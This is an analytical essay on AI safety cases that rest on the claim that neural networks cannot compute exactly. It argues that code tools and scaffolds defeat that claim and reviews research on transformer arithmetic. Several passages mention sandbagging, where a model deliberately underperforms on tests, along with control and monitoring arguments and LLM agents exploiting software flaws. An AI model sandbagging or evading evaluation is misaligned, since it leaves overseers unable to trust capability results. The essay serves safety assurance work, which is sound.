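# Safety cases that rely on neural networks being bad at exact computation

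## Safety cases, language models and the tools they use

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft, and in the last few years researchers, governments and AI companies have tried to adapt them to large AI models. Some of these arguments rely on the claim that neural networks, because of how they are built, cannot compute exactly and so cannot do long arithmetic, break ciphers or search for working exploits (inputs or programs that use a software flaw to break into a system). This claim, which we call the computation premise, is about a network working alone, but the products that companies release can often run programs, look things up and try again after a failure.

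### What goes into a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) names three disasters that spread the practice: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Before safety cases, such industries had mostly assured safety by following design rules. With a safety case, reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*). The UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has adopted, limits the argument's scope to whether the system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

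A hospital infusion pump, for example, feeds a drug into a patient's bloodstream at a set rate. It has a battery so that the patient can walk about, and the drug stops if the battery runs out. Weinstock and Goodenough (2009), in *Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices*, consider the claim that, on battery power, the pump's alarms start between ten and fifteen minutes before the battery runs out. The evidence is the measured times between alarm and shutdown in tests. The argument is the reasoning from those times to the claim, and it has to account for the test conditions. Old batteries drain faster than new ones, and a heavier electrical load shortens the time left, so testing only new batteries under a light load would show very little about pumps on a ward.

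Engineers often draw this reasoning as a tree. In the notation described in Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a claim is a statement that is either true or false, an evidence node points to a report or a set of data, and an argument node explains how the evidence supports the claim. Adelard, the firm that developed the notation, treats the argument node as optional where the audience will find the support obvious, so a safety case can depend heavily on a premise that nobody has written down.

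*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a worked outline of an argument that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The argument relies mainly on two moves within such a tree. Decomposition splits a claim into parts. For example, the claim that the pump is safe becomes the claims that it doesn't deliver too much of the drug, that it doesn't deliver too little, and so on through the list of hazards. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. For example, the claim that the pump on the ward will sound its alarm in time is replaced with the claim that the pump on the test bench did. Every substitution adds a side-claim that the two things are alike in the respects that matter, which somebody has to defend.

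A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might fail despite its evidence. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), distinguish rebutting, undermining and undercutting defeaters. In the battery alarm example, a pump whose alarm came four minutes before shutdown would rebut the claim. A faulty stopwatch would undermine the evidence. Testing only new batteries would undercut the inference, since the measurements could all be correct and the conclusion still doubtful. They argue that confidence in a claim grows only as people identify such doubts and remove them. In one of their examples, about the markings on a pump's keypad, the evidence removes four of six doubts and leaves two open. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024), require the developer either to refute each defeater or to accept it openly as a residual risk.

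Weinstock and Goodenough point out that even if the pump's alarm passes every test, the patient can still lose the drug if the nurse is out of earshot or needs twelve minutes to reach the bed. The hazard depends on the ward and the staff as well as the pump, but the requirement covered only the pump. This problem matters well beyond hospitals.

Hawkins describes the badly flawed safety case for an RAF Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The safety case had missed the key dangers, and the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found it "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Hawkins attributes weak safety cases in general partly to confirmation bias, in which people who set out to show that a system is safe collect the evidence that agrees with them.

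### Inability and its alternatives

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments open to an AI developer into four kinds. Suppose the worry is that a model could help someone break into a power company's network. An inability argument is that the model could not do this even without safeguards. A control argument is that restrictions and monitoring would stop the model even if it were able to help. A trustworthiness argument is that the model is able to help but would behave as the developer intended, even when users push hard for something else. A deference argument relies on the judgment of other AI systems, once people have good grounds to think those systems at least as credible as human experts. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to use these arguments in roughly that order as models became more powerful.

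Inability is a demanding standard because, on their definition, it must hold in any realistic setting, including one where the model runs on an unmonitored server with substantial computing power. Testers can seldom try the real harm, so they devise proxy tasks, whose results stand in for the real-world capability. If the model fails these tasks even after being trained to pass them, the testers infer that it would also fail to cause the real harm. Clymer and colleagues already identified a weakness in this inference in 2024. People outside the company may surround the model with better software than the testers built, and the testers will probably not have found the best software for any given task.

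Developers still relied on inability arguments, which Goemans and colleagues call the simplest and best understood kind. With these arguments, developers don't have to show what a model would do if it could cause harm, or whether monitoring would catch it, and they can use capability tests they were already running. Inability was also plausible for some dangers. In 2024, AISI thought that existing models lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, and that arguments from capability tests were therefore enough.

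Buhl and colleagues did not expect this to last, and for some dangers it has not. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that four companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, say their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and cite safeguards instead of inability. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misaligned models in high-stakes settings lists eight claims. Only the first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and several of the others concern mitigation. A mixed case like this can survive a flaw in its inability argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) makes this point about its own example, where many of the listed defeaters would be fatal to an inability argument on its own. The computation premise therefore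 matters most in safety cases that still rely on inability alone.

Full safety cases for AI remain some way off. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes them as an "aspirational north star". Feakins and colleagues argue that too much of the AI literature comes down to the developer having looked for problems and found none. They say an aircraft is safe to fly because its engineers made particular decisions throughout its design, not because it got through testing without crashing.

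The computation premise seems to answer this complaint, which may partly explain its appeal. It attributes the failures that testers observed to the network's design, which gives a reason to expect failures in untested settings too. However, the network is only one part of the system that people use.

### From tokens to tools

A language model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers, set during training, that a computer combines with an input to produce an output. The input is text split into tokens, the units a model reads and writes. A token is often a word or part of one, and a long number usually takes up several. In a forward pass, the computer runs the text so far through the network's layers to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Software then picks one token, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, so a 300-token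 reply takes 300 forward passes.

A language model of the standard design has a fixed number of layers, however difficult the question is. The calculation for the next token has to fit within those layers, whether the token finishes a nursery rhyme or begins the answer to a multiplication problem.

A chain of thought loosens this constraint. The model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and each step becomes part of the input to later passes, much as a person writes down the steps of a calculation to avoid holding them all in mind. Many current models do this routinely and at length. The network is only producing text, so a model that writes a chain of thought but has no tools is still a bare model.

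Tools give a language model access to computation outside its neural network. A tool call is text in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its input. Software outside the network recognises the call, carries it out and inserts the result into the text, and the next forward pass processes the result with the rest of the text. With code execution, the tool runs a program that the model has written and returns the output. The scaffold is the program around the model that manages this process. It can provide the tools, store notes between steps, check results and retry failed attempts. The system consists of the model, its tools, its scaffold, its budget of time and money, and its users. Clymer and colleagues similarly define a "macrosystem" that includes AI models, ordinary software and people.

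### One sum, with and without code

4,817 × 3,926 is 18,911,542. A language model without tools that answers immediately has to produce the opening "18" before it has written any working, and the remaining digits in a few more passes. The opening is easy to estimate, since 4,800 × 3,900 is about 18.7 million, and the final 2 follows from 7 × 6 = 42. The middle digits are harder because they depend on many pairs of digits and on the carries between them. If the model makes a mistake, it may well be in the middle digits, with the length, beginning and end of the answer still correct.

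With a chain of thought, the same bare model can proceed as a schoolchild would:

- 4,817 × 3,000 = 14,451,000
- 4,817 × 900 = 4,335,300
- 4,817 × 20 = 96,340
- 4,817 × 6 = 28,902

The four products add up to 18,911,542. Each line is easier than the whole multiplication, but one wrong digit in any line, or a mistake in the addition, makes the total wrong. Longer numbers need more lines, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

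Now suppose the model can execute code. It writes a tool call containing `print(4817 * 3926)`. An interpreter, the program that runs the code, has the processor multiply the two numbers exactly and returns 18911542. The model adds the commas and reports the answer. The network had to recognise the multiplication as a job for code, copy eight digits correctly, write one valid line and copy the result back, but it never multiplied anything itself. For two forty-digit numbers, the line would be longer but otherwise the same. A scaffold could also check the answer by dividing it by 3,926, and start again if the result were not 4,817.

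The model can still make mistakes, but of a different sort. It might not use the tool, or it might misread the question and write a program that accurately calculates something other than what was asked.

The developer doesn't have to supply the interpreter. A user can copy the model's code from a chat window, run it on a laptop and paste the result back. This is a problem for an inability argument, because it has to hold in any realistic setting, and all of those include laptops. A developer could withhold code execution and show that nobody can restore it, but that would be a control argument, which would need evidence about the restriction as well as the network.

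An argument that moves from the bare model to the deployed product is thus a substitution, like moving from the test bench to the ward, and its side-claim is that the tools make no difference that matters. Long (2026) warns in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that if engineers draw the boundary of a system too small, the safety argument will never address some of the risks. A boundary around the network alone leaves out the interpreter, the scaffold and the user's laptop. Tools do not remove every limit, however. A model that cannot work out which program to write gains little from being able to run one, and some calculations are too large for any computer. Whoever judges the argument therefore has to settle, for each dangerous task, whether a limit of the bare model is also a limit of the system.

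## Finding the claim about computation in a safety argument

Settling that question requires finding the computation premise, which published safety arguments seldom state in full. It tends to appear as a brief explanation after a poor test result. Sometimes it is unstated, and the only sign of it is that the conclusion covers more tasks than the testers tried. Suppose a developer reports that a model failed forty security exercises and concludes that it could not help anyone break into a power company. The developer needs some reason to expect the same result on untested tasks. The reason may be that the exercises were easier than the real attack. It may also be that neural networks can't do that kind of work, in which case the computation premise is part of the safety case, whether or not the developer states it.

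### The GPT-4 system card

A system card is a developer's report on a model's risks and test results at release. In the GPT-4 system card, from March 2023, OpenAI wrote that the model had "significant limitations for cybersecurity operations". It attributed these to the model's tendency to produce false or nonsensical statements ("hallucination") and to its limited context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Outside security experts hired by OpenAI found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in source code if the code fit in the context window, but was poor at building exploits for them.

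Neither of these causes is the computation premise. Developers can enlarge a context window, and by 2025 some models had windows of a million tokens or more, according to *Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025). Training can lower the rate of hallucination, and OpenAI reported in the same card that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points above its predecessor at avoiding one form of it. Anyone who read the card as evidence that language models by their nature cannot write exploits was adding a claim that the card did not make.

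Other parts of the card gave reasons not to add it. One tester connected GPT-4 to chemistry tools, including a literature search and a program that proposes ways to make a compound, and the combination found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI advised evaluating powerful systems in context, because people use models together with tools and organisations.

The finding about exploits soon looked dated. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes a test of GPT-4 as an agent, with a scaffold that let it take actions and use the results. It exploited all but two of the known software flaws in the test, a success rate of 87%. The agent worked from descriptions of the flaws, so the result isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's. GPT-3.5 and every open-source model in the same test exploited none. All these models are transformers, the standard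 design for language models, so that design can't explain why only GPT-4 succeeded. The paper suggests that the weaker models were much worse at using tools.

### "Cannot" and "did not"

A claim based on tests is about how particular models did on particular tasks. *AICrypto* (2025), for example, includes a multiple-choice question that requires finding the number from 0 to 66 that leaves a remainder of 14 when multiplied by 44 and then divided by 67. The answer is 46, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Doubao Seed 1.6 both got it wrong. This is decent evidence that those two models had trouble with modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders, but it doesn't show that a neural network has to have this trouble.

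Authors often word a finding about the models they tested as a claim about language models in general. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that all the models it tested struggled with medium and hard ciphers, and concludes that language models "cannot generalize to arbitrary substitution of characters". On a cipher that simply reverses the alphabet, the GPT models produced text close to the right answer but seldom exactly right. The paper's explanation is that text enciphered this way was probably rare in the training data, which a developer could fix with more examples, although the errors could also be a sign of a network that is bad at exact computation.

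*Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026), a review of threats to encryption, states the computation premise most plainly. Mothukuri and Parizi report that language models had no success against any properly implemented modern encryption algorithm. They attribute this to "fundamental architectural constraints", which they expect to remain even with larger models and more training data, and they want organisations to rely on these constraints when assessing threats.

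Their main test evidence is a benchmark of 2,358 decryption problems, on which the best of 18 models solved 45%. They describe its nine ciphers as classical, so it isn't clear how the benchmark could show anything about modern encryption. They also point out that nobody has a practical attack on full AES, the most widely used modern cipher. So if a model fails to break AES, we can't tell whether the network is weak or the cipher is strong. Four months after the review, *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tested agents that write and run scripts. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), answers the question of whether language models can do cryptanalysis with "increasingly yes".

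Sikka and Sikka base their argument only on the transformer's design. They estimate that a transformer performs on the order of N² × d operations on a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, however hard the question is. On their computer, a small Llama model performed about 109 billion operations for any 17-token prompt. They conclude that a model cannot correctly carry out a task that needs more operations than the model performs, and they extend this to agents.

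A fixed amount of computation per token is a real limit, but it doesn't support the computation premise. Multiplying two forty-digit numbers by the school method takes 1,600 single-digit products and some additions, a tiny fraction of 109 billion operations. If a model gets the answer wrong, the cause isn't a shortage of operations. This paper therefore wouldn't support a safety case's claim that networks are bad at long multiplication.

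Commentary for a general audience also tends to blur the distinction between being unreliable and being unable. Futurism's *Double Agent* quotes Vishal Sikka on AI agents: "There is no way they can be reliable". Suppose he is right, and a model gets each step of a 1,000-step task right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the task without a mistake in about 37% of attempts. That is too unreliable for running a power station, but an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked can make three attempts, with about a 75% chance that at least one succeeds. Errors that theory makes unavoidable can also be rare, as the title of *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) states.

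When reviewing a safety case, it helps to restate each claim that a model "cannot" do something as a report of what it failed to do in testing, including which model was tested, on what tasks, with what tools and over how many attempts. Any part of the claim that goes beyond that report needs its own support.

### Where the premise would sit in a cyber safety case

The template by Goemans and colleagues gives each claim its own box, which makes it easier to see where a safety case might rely on the computation premise, although the template itself doesn't contain that premise.

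The top-level objective is that the system poses no unacceptable risk. The argument then divides by type of risk, with cyber risk divided further into conventional attacks, which use known techniques, and novel ones, which nobody can list in advance. For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk models, each combining an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. In the worked example, the attacker is a technical non-expert, perhaps a data analyst with $1,000 to spend, who wants to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the AI system would not raise this person's ability to that of someone with one to three years' cybersecurity experience.

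The proxy tasks are two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver has to recover a hidden string from a target system. One set involves finding flaws and the other exploiting them, and each has a score that the model must not exceed. The test results come below the proxy tasks in the argument, along with claims that the testers made no serious errors and tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities.

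The computation premise could first enter when developers choose risk models. Goemans and colleagues advise them to test at least the easiest ones, reasoning that a system that can't help with basic attacks is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere. A team convinced that networks can't calculate may leave attacks on encryption off its list, and the safety case would then contain no claim about them for a reviewer to check. Which attacks are easiest also depends on whether a person or a computer does the work. A calculation that would take a person weeks by hand may take a computer less than a second, so an attack that looks advanced by human standards could be within reach of a model that can run code.

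With the proxy tasks, the premise would support the argument that because the model failed a small exercise involving some calculation, it will fail the real attack, which involves more. Goemans and colleagues list as a defeater that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the system is bad at. Long calculations without a code tool would be an obvious choice.

The premise can do the most damage when it shapes the test conditions, because the results can then seem to confirm it. A team that thinks the model is bad at calculation may see little point in letting it run code, and the model then fails because it lacks that tool. Such a test would not meet the template's definition of a realistic setting, which includes scaffolding, a computing budget and internet access. A reviewer should therefore look for missing tools as well as for claims about what networks can't do.

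Goemans and colleagues offer no capability tests for novel attacks. They rely instead on monitoring after release, a commitment to revise the safety case if new risks emerge, and a plan for taking the system offline. A general limit on what networks can compute would be very useful here, because it would apply even to attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The template would allow a proof of such a limit, since it lists mathematical proofs among the kinds of evidence a developer may use. But the proof would support a claim about the network, whereas every claim in the template is about the AI system.

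### The argument in four steps

Take the claim that a chat assistant could not recover the key to a badly encrypted file. Written out in full, an inability argument from the computation premise would go as follows:

1. Neural networks compute inexactly.
2. Recovering the key needs exact computation.
3. Nothing else in the system supplies exact computation.
4. Therefore the system cannot recover the key.

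If the argument were drawn as a tree, step 4 would be at the top and the other three steps beneath it. Steps 1 and 2 show only that the network could not recover the key by itself. A conclusion about the system also requires step 3, which authors usually leave out.

Mothukuri and Parizi, for instance, give several arguments for step 1, drawn from studies of how networks do arithmetic and from a proof about transformers. For step 2, they cite the many rounds of scrambling in a modern cipher. They don't address step 3, although their own review describes language models using outside software, including a program that checks security protocols for flaws.

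Sikka and Sikka come closer, since they explicitly apply their theorem to agents, but they count only the operations that the language model performs. One of their examples is checking that a route through twenty cities is the shortest possible, which by brute force means comparing about 10^17 routes. Standard algorithms avoid comparing every route, so a laptop can solve this problem exactly in a short time. An agent that runs such a program gets the right answer without the language model doing the computation that the theorem rules out for it. Sikka and Sikka more or less concede this when they mention composite systems as a way around the limits they describe.

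To defend step 3, a developer would need to list everything the model's output could reach, including any interpreter or calculator, the programs the scaffold uses to check answers, other models, the people who read the replies, and, for a public chat product, the users' computers. The developer would then have to show that each one is absent or cannot do the calculation, because a single working interpreter is enough to refute the step.

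A developer might then fall back on the weaker claim that the model has access to exact computation but can't write a program that uses it properly. That may well be true of a given model and task, but it is a claim about programming, and networks being bad at multiplication is no evidence for it. The safety case would then depend on tests of how well the model writes code, and no longer on the argument from the network's design.

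### Dangerous tasks that need little calculation

Step 2 also needs checking, because much harmful work involves hardly any arithmetic. The experts who found GPT-4 poor at building exploits also found that, given the right background on a target, it wrote realistic messages for tricking people into giving up access. Goemans and colleagues list this kind of targeted deception among the attacks a developer may have to consider, and an argument about exact computation is irrelevant to it.

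Even with encryption, the step is weaker than it looks. Mothukuri and Parizi describe CryptoScope, a system in which a language model reads cryptographic code with the help of a reference library. When run on 20 real codebases, it found nine previously undisclosed flaws in widely used open-source projects. The cipher in such a project may be sound while the code around it omits a check or generates keys badly, and finding that kind of mistake mostly requires reading the code.

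Researchers have reported that specialised neural networks, which are not language models, can recover secret keys from a device by analysing its power consumption. In one experiment a single measurement was enough, even though the device had protections against this kind of attack. The networks only have to recognise patterns in noisy signals, which neural networks do well, so they can obtain an AES key without breaking AES itself.

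Step 2 goes wrong when it is written with only one method in mind. A safety case depends on whether getting hold of the key requires exact computation, and it doesn't, even if breaking the cipher mathematically does. Buhl and colleagues make the same point more generally when they require a safety case to argue about outcomes, not about whether the product follows a particular design.

### What an argument from design could offer

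An argument from design would be valuable if it worked, because it would avoid several weaknesses of testing, most obviously incomplete coverage. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their plan for novel attacks could fail, since harm may come faster than monitors can respond, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A proof that no network of a certain kind could perform a certain computation would cover every attack that depends on that computation, including attacks nobody has imagined.

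Such a proof would also hold if the model were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging makes a test result weak evidence of what a model can do, but it doesn't change a limit that follows from the number of layers. Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but they included it in the template because later models might be.

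Attackers with better resources than the testers are a similar problem. A state might use a private collection of software flaws to train a model further than any evaluator had managed. Such training changes a network's weights but normally not its number of layers, so a limit based on the number of layers would still hold. This would help meet Clymer and colleagues' requirement for inability arguments that the system remain incapable even as people modify it after release.

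Domunco, Draguns and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Cryptographic Limits of Transformer Networks*, have started on something like this. They want safety evaluations to include "structural guarantees" about what a transformer could compute. They took several constructions for hash functions, which turn a message of any length into a short fingerprint, and worked out how large a circuit each one needs and how to build that circuit into a transformer. For a single block of input to Keccak, a widely used family of hash functions, they found that

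depth = 6 × (number of rounds) + 2,

where a round is one pass of scrambling and the depth is the number of layers in the circuit. Their toy version with one round therefore needs eight layers. By the same formula, the 24 rounds of the full-sized function would need 146.

The result shows that 146 layers are enough for one particular circuit that computes the full function. It doesn't show that a transformer with 80 layers can't compute the function in one forward pass, because somebody else might find a shallower circuit. Domunco and colleagues note that the constants in the formula come from the software they used to build theirs. A safety argument needs a result showing that no network below a certain size can compute the function, however it is arranged, and such results are much harder to prove.

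Even then, the proof would apply only to the network by itself. The infusion pump from the hospital example has a similar limit. Its battery stores a fixed amount of energy, so an engineer doesn't need to test the pump on every ward to calculate its maximum running time. The calculation is correct, but it no longer applies once a nurse plugs the pump into the wall.

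## Checking what a network can calculate on its own

The first step of the argument, that neural networks compute inexactly, can mean that no network of a given design could do the calculation, whatever its weights, that a network could do it but ordinary training doesn't find the right weights, or only that trained models sometimes get it wrong. Anyone making a safety case has to specify which of these it relies on, because some of these limits last longer than others. A limit on what a design can express holds until the design changes, while a better training method could remove a limit on what training finds within months. An unreliable model may need only a second attempt to get the calculation right. Long multiplication is the usual test case, and researchers have studied it at all three levels.

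### Why carries make multiplication hard

In an addition, each column holds two digits, and the carry into the next column is never more than 1. In a multiplication, the columns fill up with products. Take 4,817 × 3,926 again. Four products land in the thousands column (7 × 3, 1 × 9, 8 × 2 and 4 × 6), and they add up to 70. The columns to the right send over a carry of 11, which makes 81, so the thousands digit is 1 and a carry of 8 moves on. In general, if we number the columns from the right, starting at 0,

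column total = (sum of all products aᵢ × bⱼ with i + j = k) + (carry from column k − 1),

where aᵢ and bⱼ are digits of the two numbers and k is the column. The last digit of the total is the digit of the answer, and whatever is left is the carry. Every digit therefore depends on all the products in its own column and, through the carries, on every column to its right.

Language models write the leading digits first, before the columns that feed carries into them, which makes carrying harder. This seldom causes trouble in addition, because a carry travels a long way only through a run of columns that each add up to 9. Models were once much worse at multiplication. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in its tests, GPT-4 got 100% of five-digit additions right but only 5% of five-digit multiplications.

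### What a transformer can express

Theorists sort problems by the circuits that can solve them. A circuit consists of layers of simple gates, each of which takes in zeros and ones and outputs a single zero or one. TC0 is the class of problems solvable by circuits whose number of layers stays the same however long the input is, and whose number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The gates can be AND, OR, NOT or majority, which outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1.

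A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and theorists have proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about its size and precision, it can only compute functions in TC0 in one forward pass. If a problem is outside TC0, a transformer can't solve it in one pass for inputs of every length. Addition and multiplication are both in TC0, so the common claim that transformers cannot multiply is not a general theorem. A safety case that cites complexity theory for that claim relies on a misreading of the theory.

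A task being in TC0 removes one obstacle to a transformer doing it, but transformers might still be unable to do everything that TC0 circuits can. In *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed by construction that transformers can multiply. For n-digit numbers, their network has a fixed number of layers and a width (how many numbers represent each token) proportional to n². For addition, neither the number of layers nor the width has to grow with n.

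The result depends on numerical precision, the number of bits used for each number inside the network. If precision stays at a small constant while the inputs get longer, the network falls into a smaller class, AC0, which has no majority gates. Addition is still in AC0 but multiplication is not, roughly because adding up a tall column of products requires counting, which circuits without majority gates do badly. Feng and colleagues prove that a low-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers would need a width that grows faster than any power of n to keep multiplying correctly. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, at different precisions. At low precision, the model still did simple addition well but became much worse at multiplication.

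This impossibility result closely resembles the computation premise, but it would be hard to use in a safety case. It shows only that a network of any given size must fail at some length, which could be ten digits or ten million. It assumes that the network writes the answer straight out. It also depends on numerical precision, which is partly up to whoever runs the model. Feng and colleagues count 4-bit and 8-bit formats as low precision and treat a 32-bit format as enough for inputs of around 100,000 tokens. A developer who released a model's weights could not stop somebody from running it in the 32-bit format.

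A transformer that writes out enough intermediate steps in a chain of thought can, in principle, imitate any computer program, using about as many steps as the program takes to run. The number of steps needed depends on the calculation, and addition needs none. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove lower bounds for several problems, including multiplication. They show that finding the middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers takes a number of steps that grows at least in proportion to N. They also give a method for finding the whole product in which the number of steps grows as N × log N, well below the N² of the school method.

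The proof uses attention, the part of a transformer layer that lets one position in the text draw on others. If the working grew more slowly than the length of the numbers, somebody could fix a small share of the input digits so that the network's answer no longer depended on the rest. The true middle digit still depends on the rest, so the network would be wrong for some inputs. The proof covers an idealised transformer in which each attention head draws on a single position, whereas real heads draw on many. It also concerns the worst case, so a network with too little working might still get most products right.

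Even if the bound holds for real models, it only means that longer multiplications need more written working, which is true for people as well. The bound would help a developer who limited the model to very little written working. The safety case would then depend on that limit and on nobody being able to lift it.

### What training finds

Many transformers fail at multiplications that their architecture could perform. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply four-digit numbers and write only the answer. With ordinary training, it got less than 1% right. They then trained a network of the same size on examples that included the intermediate steps, removing a few more steps in each round until only the question and answer remained. By the end, this network also wrote only the answer, and it got 100% right.

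The first network had learned the two rightmost digits of the answer and the leftmost one, then one more, but never the four in the middle. A bigger network with twelve layers got stuck in the same way. Bai and colleagues then made a small change to the training, having the network also predict the running total in each column, and it learned to multiply without ever seeing the steps written out. A developer who had tested only the first network could easily have concluded that two layers, or even twelve, are not enough for four-digit multiplication.

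Amiri and colleagues describe one likely reason for the difficulty. Changing almost any digit of the input can change the middle digits of the product. A network that responds this sharply to every digit tends to have finely balanced weights that a slight change would spoil, and training seldom produces such weights.

The format of the numbers can matter as much as the training method. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (October 2026), Satariyan, Cousin and Biau trained transformers with 4.8 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on a million four-digit multiplications. When the digits had spaces between them, the best of three models gave exactly the right answer 89% of the time, and the others reached 80% and 78%. The one model trained without spaces reached 1%. Comparing the best of three runs with a single run favors the spaced format, but the gap is too large for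 luck to plausibly explain.

They suggest that a space gives the network a position it can use solely to prepare the next digit. In the compact format, the same position has to represent one digit and predict another. They haven't yet tested this against a simpler explanation, that the spaces add tokens and so give the network more computation for each answer. Either way, a test of the compact model would have shown near-total failure at a task that the same network can mostly learn. With a chain of thought, it reached 100%.

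Two other studies of small transformers show how easily a poor result can come from the set-up. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) got a tiny transformer to multiply five-digit numbers with over 99.9% accuracy, partly by having it write the answer backwards, so that each carry was available when it was needed. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Kasliwal (2026) taught small models to write out their steps. The models learned to add and subtract perfectly, but at first got only 4% of divisions right. Switching to the digit-by-digit method that children learn, and teaching the skills in order, raised this to 86.7% for single-digit divisors.

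Accuracy on multiplication never rose above 8% in Kasliwal's experiments. The models usually got the individual products right, but the prescribed working then required them to add as many as nine numbers at once. A better layout might well fix that. Accuracy also fell to zero on four-digit numbers, which were longer than any in training. This failure looks more serious, because it shows that the models had learned procedures that worked only at familiar lengths.

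The claim that neural networks cannot multiply is too broad, even where a narrower claim about transformers would be fair. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, used a neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that a 321-parameter network updates repeatedly, based only on each cell's neighbours. After training on binary numbers of two to six digits, it multiplied correctly in every test, up to numbers of 4,096 binary digits, or about 1,230 decimal digits. It had a lot of help, because the grid started with all the products of digit pairs filled in, and the software rounded every cell to a whole number after each update, which stopped small errors from building up. Transformers in the same set-up learned a single update perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it.

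The narrower claim also has a counterexample. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that can also read images, to do pencil-and-paper arithmetic on a sheet divided into cells. In each forward pass, the model sees three cells and outputs the results of one step, such as a digit and a carry. Ordinary software writes these down and moves to the next cells, but it never calculates any digits of the result. Only 2,446 different views can occur, however long the numbers are. Mohsenvand tested all of them on a laptop, and the model got every one right.

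The model is therefore exact on numbers of any length, as long as the software around it works properly. That scaffold means it isn't strictly a bare model, but the network does all the arithmetic. Before the extra training, the same model got 12 of the 2,446 views right. The training added about 1% more parameters and left the design otherwise unchanged.

### How the networks add and multiply

Researchers can also look inside a network to see what it has learned. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues did this with four general-purpose language models, including Llama3-8B. They used short problems in which every number, including the answer, was a single token, so that the model had to answer in one forward pass.

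Nikankin and colleagues found that the models use a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb, and saw no sign of the column method. For a problem like 226 − 68, many separate neurons (the small units within each layer) each respond to a simple pattern. One responds when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and makes all the numbers in that range more likely. Others respond to other features, such as the range that one of the inputs falls in. Each neuron slightly raises the likelihood of the answers that fit its pattern, and 158 fits the most patterns. About 200 neurons in each relevant layer, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to account for most of the models' accuracy. When the researchers switched off the neurons for a particular rule, the models got worse at the problems that the rule applied to.

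This is probably the best evidence for the everyday form of the computation premise. Rules of thumb work well on small, common numbers, but there may not be enough of them that fit a large, unfamiliar one. However, the evidence is about older models answering immediately. A model that writes out its working can break a long multiplication into small pieces, such as 7 × 8, for which rules of thumb may be good enough.

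Networks can also learn a method much closer to the column method. In the two-layer model that learned to multiply, Bai and colleagues found that attention selected pairs of digits, stored information about their products at earlier positions in the text, and retrieved what was needed for each digit of the answer. Satariyan and colleagues found that the network's internal state at the space before each digit lay on a ring, and that the position around the ring corresponded to the size of the carry.

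To check that the network was using this, they took pairs of multiplications that almost always had the same column sum but different carries, and copied the internal state at that one position from the first problem into the second. For the thousands digit, the network then gave the answer that fitted the copied carry in up to 84% of cases. The mistakes remaining at the end of training were nearly all off by one, which is what a slight misreading of the ring would produce.

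The rules of thumb in pretrained models result from their training and don't show that transformers must do arithmetic this way. Satariyan and colleagues point out that ordinary training never forced those models to develop a systematic way to carry digits. A developer who cites this "bag of heuristics" in a safety case is therefore describing only particular models, and would need to re-examine them after any further training on arithmetic.

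### How current models do on long arithmetic

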